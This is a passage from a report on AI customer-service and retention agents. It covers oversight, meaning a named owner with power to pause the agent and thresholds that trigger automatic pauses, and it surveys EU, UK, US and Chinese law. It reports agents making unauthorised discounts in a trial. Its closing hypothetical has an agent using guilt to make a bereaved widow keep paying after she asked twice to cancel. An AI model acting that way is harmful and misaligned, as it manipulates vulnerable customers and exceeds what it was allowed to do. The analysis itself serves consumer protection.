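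Targets have to change as well. A company that still expects the old number of calls per day will push employees to hurry the customers who most need time. It should compare hard calls only with other hard calls, and measure whether the employee solved the problem. Sentiment scores should not affect pay, since an employee can't make a grieving customer sound happy. With these changes, managers will find it harder to compare employees' work, and some employees may spend longer on calls than they need to.

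A company should consult staff before it buys the software, while it can still choose a different product or none. Staff know which calls look simple but aren't, and they can try the system on real cases. Consultation takes time, and staff may object to a useful tool because they fear for their jobs. But earlier consultation might have helped Commonwealth Bank of Australia avoid its public reversal over job cuts.

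If a company keeps automated scores, employees need a way to challenge them, a measure the British call centre research also supports. The reviewer should listen to the recording, understand how the software produces the score and be able to change the score. The company should not cut an employee's pay over a disputed score until the review is over. Reviews take managers' time, and if there are too many challenges to handle, the company should check the software for problems before it limits the right to a review.

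### Giving someone the power to stop the agent

Each department may approve its own part of an agent without considering how the whole conversation affects customers. It would be sensible to make one named person responsible for the whole conversation, with access to transcripts, complaints and staff reports. This owner needs the authority to switch the agent off, because without it they would mainly be someone to blame. Their bonus should not depend on retention or containment. The arrangement takes part of a senior manager's time and will sometimes delay a launch.

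Before launch, the owner should require tests on past conversations and then a limited trial with real customers, because the two can give different results. One version of Stoianov and colleagues' agent imitated employees' standard answers and won 74% of the style comparisons that had a clear winner. With real customers, it closed fewer conversations without an employee's help than the final version, and experts found more critical errors in its answers.

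Before launch, the team required the agent to make critical errors in fewer than 5% of the conversations that experts reviewed, and the final agent made them in 0.7%. A 5% limit would be far too lenient for refunds or debt, because one customer in twenty could receive seriously wrong advice. A company should set its limits according to how much a mistake could harm the customer.

After launch, the agent should pause automatically when problems reach set limits. In Tannenbaum's trial, the limits were unauthorised offers in more than 0.1% of a site's conversations, complaints at more than three times the usual rate, or a single incident that a reviewer thought could seriously harm a customer. Unauthorised discounts paused the agent on two sites for a total of five days. The limits therefore worked in practice, though the trial doesn't show how much harm they prevented.

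Alarm fatigue can affect managers too. If an AI judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations, its false alarms alone would breach a 0.1% limit on guilt appeals every week. A person should therefore confirm flagged messages before they count towards a limit. Failed cancellations and unauthorised refunds are easier to verify from account records, so they are better suited to triggering automatic pauses.

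Pausing an AI agent is useful only if customers can still get help. LinkedIn introduces changes gradually, can return to an earlier version and sends people to human support when the AI fails. When faulty data got into its search system, it redirected questions to a safe set of articles, which cut recovery time from hours to minutes. Wang and colleagues present this as a lesson from running the system, not as an experimental result. A company that has cut most of its service staff will find it harder to pause its agent.

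A company's contract with its AI supplier should require notice before the supplier changes the model or voice, time to repeat the tests, access to transcripts, and a working earlier version to return to. It should also prevent the supplier from adding sales instructions that the company cannot see. These terms are proposals. They may raise the price and delay improvements, and a small company may not have the bargaining power to get them all. If it can get only one, it should probably insist on notice of model changes, because a new model could put more pressure on customers even if the company changed nothing.

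## What the law requires

As of early December 2026, ordinary consumer law is the main legal restraint on an AI agent that pressures customers to stay. The newer AI laws mostly require disclosure, protect employees or cover companion apps.

### The EU's bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. The ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only when four conditions are met:

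1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

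The word "purposefully" makes it unclear whether the law covers a company that sets only a sales target but whose model appeals to customers' guilt without being told to. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the word broadly enough to include a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

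The fourth condition, significant harm, probably excludes most sales pressure. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. A tariff that costs £10 a month too much would rarely qualify, but a loan that a customer in debt cannot repay might.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban does not require a manipulative technique, but it has the same threshold of significant harm. Poverty can count as such a situation. Under the guidelines, loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it, and grief probably does not either.

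Breaking either ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, but did not relax the bans on manipulation.

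### Inferring employees' emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission gives call centres as one example. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), they may not use webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions, such as anger. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban covers remote work and every stage of employment, from recruitment to dismissal.

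According to CMS, another law firm, the guidelines leave two things a call centre might do outside the ban: tracking customers' emotions from their voices, and inferring emotions from written text. Voice tracking of customers is outside it because customers are not at work, and text analysis is outside it because the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a voice or a face.

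An EU employer may not use software that judges an employee's warmth from the pitch of his voice, but the ban does not cover software that counts the sympathetic phrases in his emails. A transcript of a phone call probably counts as text too, even though it is made from speech. The distinction is odd for employees, because an employer could use a low score from either kind of software to cut the same bonus. If one system analyses both sides of a call, the company must ensure that it infers emotions only from the customer's voice.

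Text-based scoring of staff will face other rules, because the Act treats AI that monitors and evaluates employees' performance as "high-risk". This brings duties such as human oversight, which were due to start in August 2026 until the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so some employers may have a reason to install scoring software early.

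### Telling customers about the AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the Act's transparency rules apply whatever a system's risk classification. An exception applies where the AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person. This could cover a chat window headed "virtual assistant", but would hardly cover a phone agent that imitates human sounds such as sighs.

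The duty falls on the provider, which can be the software supplier or a company that has an agent built and uses it under its own name. The company using the system has a separate duty to tell customers if the system infers their emotions from their voices or faces. This duty does not apply if the agent infers emotions from the words in a transcript.

Neither duty requires the company to reveal that the agent has a retention target, although Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests customers would benefit more from knowing this. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

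The timetable after the July amendments is as follows.

| Date | What began or will begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerability and inferring employees' emotions |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose AI and emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of synthetic speech and text, for systems already on the market before August |
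| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for permitted emotion recognition and for AI that evaluates employees |

Data protection law also limits how a company can use what customers confide. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that collects personal information for one purpose cannot freely reuse it for an incompatible one. So a company would struggle to justify passing Mrs Lowther's remark about her lonely evenings from the cancellation line to the sales team.

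### EU consumer law, now and proposed

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers anything a business does to sell to consumers, in any medium, so it applies to AI agents. It bans misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means using a position of power to apply pressure.

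Among other factors, courts must consider whether the business knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement, and whether it put disproportionate barriers in the way of someone trying to end a contract. Both factors are closely relevant to cancellation calls. The directive does not require significant harm, and it covers decisions to keep a contract as well as decisions to buy. An attempt that fails with one customer can still break the law if it would probably have worked on the average customer. Here the directive comes closer than the AI Act to the idea that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails.

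Since 19 June 2026, EU rules have required businesses that sell through a website or app to give customers an online function for withdrawing from a contract. It covers only the cooling-off period, usually 14 days, so it would not help someone leaving after fifteen years.

The same rules let people buying financial services online ask for a human instead of a chatbot before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. Wilson, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, reported in July 2026 that shoppers would soon have such a right, but the existing right does not cover broadband. Spain went further in December 2025, when it passed a law that entitles customers of large companies and essential services to speak to a person on request. The law gave companies a year to adapt.

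On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

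Article 10 of the proposal would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". A similar EU rule currently covers only online platforms. The proposal also lists designs that would always be unlawful. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech article by Dolejš, reports that one of them is presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice. A clear example would be a button that reads "No thanks, I don't care about my family's safety". It is less clear whether a telephone call with an AI agent would count as an online interface.

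Other parts of the proposal would write existing interpretations into the law. For example, continuing to use a service would expressly count as a decision that the law protects, and personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, could make someone vulnerable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome both changes in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, but leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough from AI agents. The Commission could itself investigate some cross-border breaches and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

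The proposal also covers AI agents that enter into contracts for consumers. Consumers would choose whether the agent needs their approval for every contract, only certain kinds or none. These rules concern shopping assistants, while a company's own retention agent would fall under the general rules on unfair practices.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its consumer law applies to AI agents in full. Since 6 April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned misleading and aggressive practices in much the same terms as the EU directive. Under the Act, people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances as well as their age or health, and those circumstances would plausibly include a recent bereavement.

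The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, published its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026 (CMA, 2026). Under the guidance, a company is responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another firm designed or supplies the agent. The company has to answer questions about prices and rights accurately, and must not make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights. If it discovers a problem, it should act quickly, especially when the agent deals with vulnerable customers.

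Under the guidance, companies should tell customers that an agent is AI if knowing this might affect their decisions, but not every agent has to introduce itself as AI. The duty probably covers most sales and retention calls, since people may react differently to sympathy once they know it comes from software.

The CMA also expects someone with suitable experience to review the agent's conversations regularly. It can decide without going to court that a company has broken the law, and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) confirms that these powers cover conduct by AI agents. The CMA may also order the company to compensate customers.

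A separate chapter of the 2024 Act, which takes effect later, will require companies that sell subscriptions to let customers cancel in a straightforward way, without unnecessary steps. It does not cover every kind of contract.

No British law specifically bans software that reads employees' emotions, but data protection and equality law still apply, for example if the software marks down speakers with a particular accent. Pannini and Benassi call for stricter legal requirements on human oversight.

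### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broad power over sales practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test mentions AI, so both apply to an AI agent as they would to an employee.

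An invented deadline is plainly deceptive, but an appeal to guilt is harder to challenge because it may contain no false claim. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 itself.

The FTC has more power over online subscriptions. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires companies that sell renewing subscriptions online to provide a simple way to stop the charges, and companies that breach it can be fined. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had signed people up to Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The case concerned web pages, not an AI agent. A federal appeals court struck down a broader "click-to-cancel" rule in July 2025, before it took full effect.

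Other federal rules cover a company's outgoing calls, but not calls from customers. The Federal Communications Commission decided in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on automated calls. A company therefore generally needs people's consent before an AI sales agent rings them.

State disclosure laws differ considerably:

- **California** has since 2019 banned bots that hide what they are in order to deceive people online into buying something.
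- **Maine** passed a law in 2025 that requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot if a reasonable person might think it was human.
- **Utah** requires most businesses to disclose their use of generative AI only when a customer clearly asks, with stricter rules for some licensed professions.

California and New York also have laws on companion chatbots, and both exempt customer service. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems that a business uses "solely" for customer service or to provide information about its own products.

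California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots used "only" for customer service or a business's operations. Both laws require covered chatbots to tell users they are not human (in California, only if someone might be misled) and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. Californians harmed by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

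The words "solely" and "only" matter most for branded companions. Suppose a coffee company's character answers questions about deliveries but also remembers customers' divorces and asks each morning how they slept. It would probably lose both exemptions because it does more than customer service, and it would also appear to meet both definitions. A retention agent that asks Mrs Lowther once how she is coping would remain exempt, even if the question is meant to keep her paying.

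The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require companies to disclose their use of AI at the start of a customer service call and transfer callers to a human in the United States on request. It would not restrict what an AI agent may say to callers who don't ask for a transfer.

### China

China has unusually detailed rules on emotional AI, but ordinary customer service falls outside them. The Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which five government agencies issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. Article 2 covers services for the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's translation in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

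Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists "intelligent customer service" among the exclusions, provided it does not involve ongoing emotional interaction. A company therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling a companion a service agent. The rules would probably cover the coffee company's character.

The boundary is still uncertain. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue that the Measures need clearer definitions. They recommend a general definition with a list of examples, and would also consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection.

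A covered service must not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or encourage emotional dependence. When a user asks to leave, it must stop promptly and not delay them by continuing the conversation, which would rule out the farewell tactics De Freitas found in companion apps. This rule does not cover ending a contract.

Fines are small compared with European ones. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000) for serious breaches or a refusal to correct problems, and up to 200,000 yuan if people's lives or health are harmed. An order to suspend the service could cost a company far more. A separate draft on "digital humans" may also affect companies with animated brand characters. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes that draft as part of the same wave of regulation.

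In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares a draft of China's Measures with the New York and California laws. Xin argues that American law lets people decide how close they get to an AI and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the relationship itself. Neither approach does much to protect someone dealing with an ordinary service agent.

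### A guilt appeal under each law

Suppose Mrs Lowther's TV provider lets bereaved customers cancel immediately without a fee. She tells its AI agent that her husband has died and asks to cancel. The agent replies, "After fifteen years, you'd leave just like that? He'd have hated to see his channels go." She asks again, and it makes the same appeal. She gives up and pays £60 a month for another eight months, or £480 in total.

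The agent introduced itself as AI and made no false claim about the contract. The company gave it a retention target but did not tell it to use guilt. The table shows how each law would probably treat the call if it took place where that law applies.

| Law | Does it reach the call? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | Probably not | £480 may not be significant harm |
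| EU AI Act, duty to disclose AI | No breach | The agent said that it was AI |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Probably | It used a known bereavement to obstruct a cancellation |
| Proposed EU Digital Fairness Act | Not yet | It is only a proposal |
| UK consumer law | Probably | Much the same test as the EU directive |
| US FTC Act | Uncertain | The agent used pressure but told no clear lie |
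| California and New York companion laws | No | Both exempt agents used only for customer service |
| China's Measures | No | There was no ongoing emotional interaction |

The company's best defence under European and British consumer law is that this was ordinary salesmanship, and that an average customer would have asked a third time. But the agent knew about the death, only the agent could end the contract during that call, and it ignored a clear second request. The case against the company would be much weaker if the agent had made one clumsy appeal and then cancelled. The company probably could not defend itself by showing that it never told the agent to use guilt, since these laws concern how it treated the customer.

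The AI Act is harder to apply. For a widow on a small pension, losing £480 could mean months of hardship, and the guidelines take such circumstances into account. The Act also mentions harm to a group. If the agent kept 100,000 people paying in this way, they would lose £48 million in total, but it is unsettled whether many modest losses add up to significant harm.

In the United States, the FTC would probably have to argue that the call was unfair. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial injury, but the company would reply that Mrs Lowther could have avoided it by insisting or ringing again. If she had bought the service online, the 2010 law on subscriptions might give the FTC a stronger case. That law requires a simple way to cancel, and an agent that twice ignores a request to cancel does not seem to provide one.

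California's automatic renewal law, as amended from July 2025, fits this call more closely. A company may make a retention offer to someone who phones to cancel, but must first tell them that they can complete the cancellation at any time by saying so. The law exempts businesses regulated by the federal or state communications authorities, so it would cover a gym or a meal-kit company, but probably not Mrs Lowther's broadband provider.

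Other rules would apply if the call had gone slightly differently. If the agent had falsely told her that she could not cancel for eight months, that would have been misleading under EU, British and American law. If it had inferred her sadness from her voice, the EU company would have had to tell her it was doing so. If an employee had taken the call and the company had scored his sympathy from his tone of voice, the company would have broken the AI Act's ban, whatever happened to her contract.
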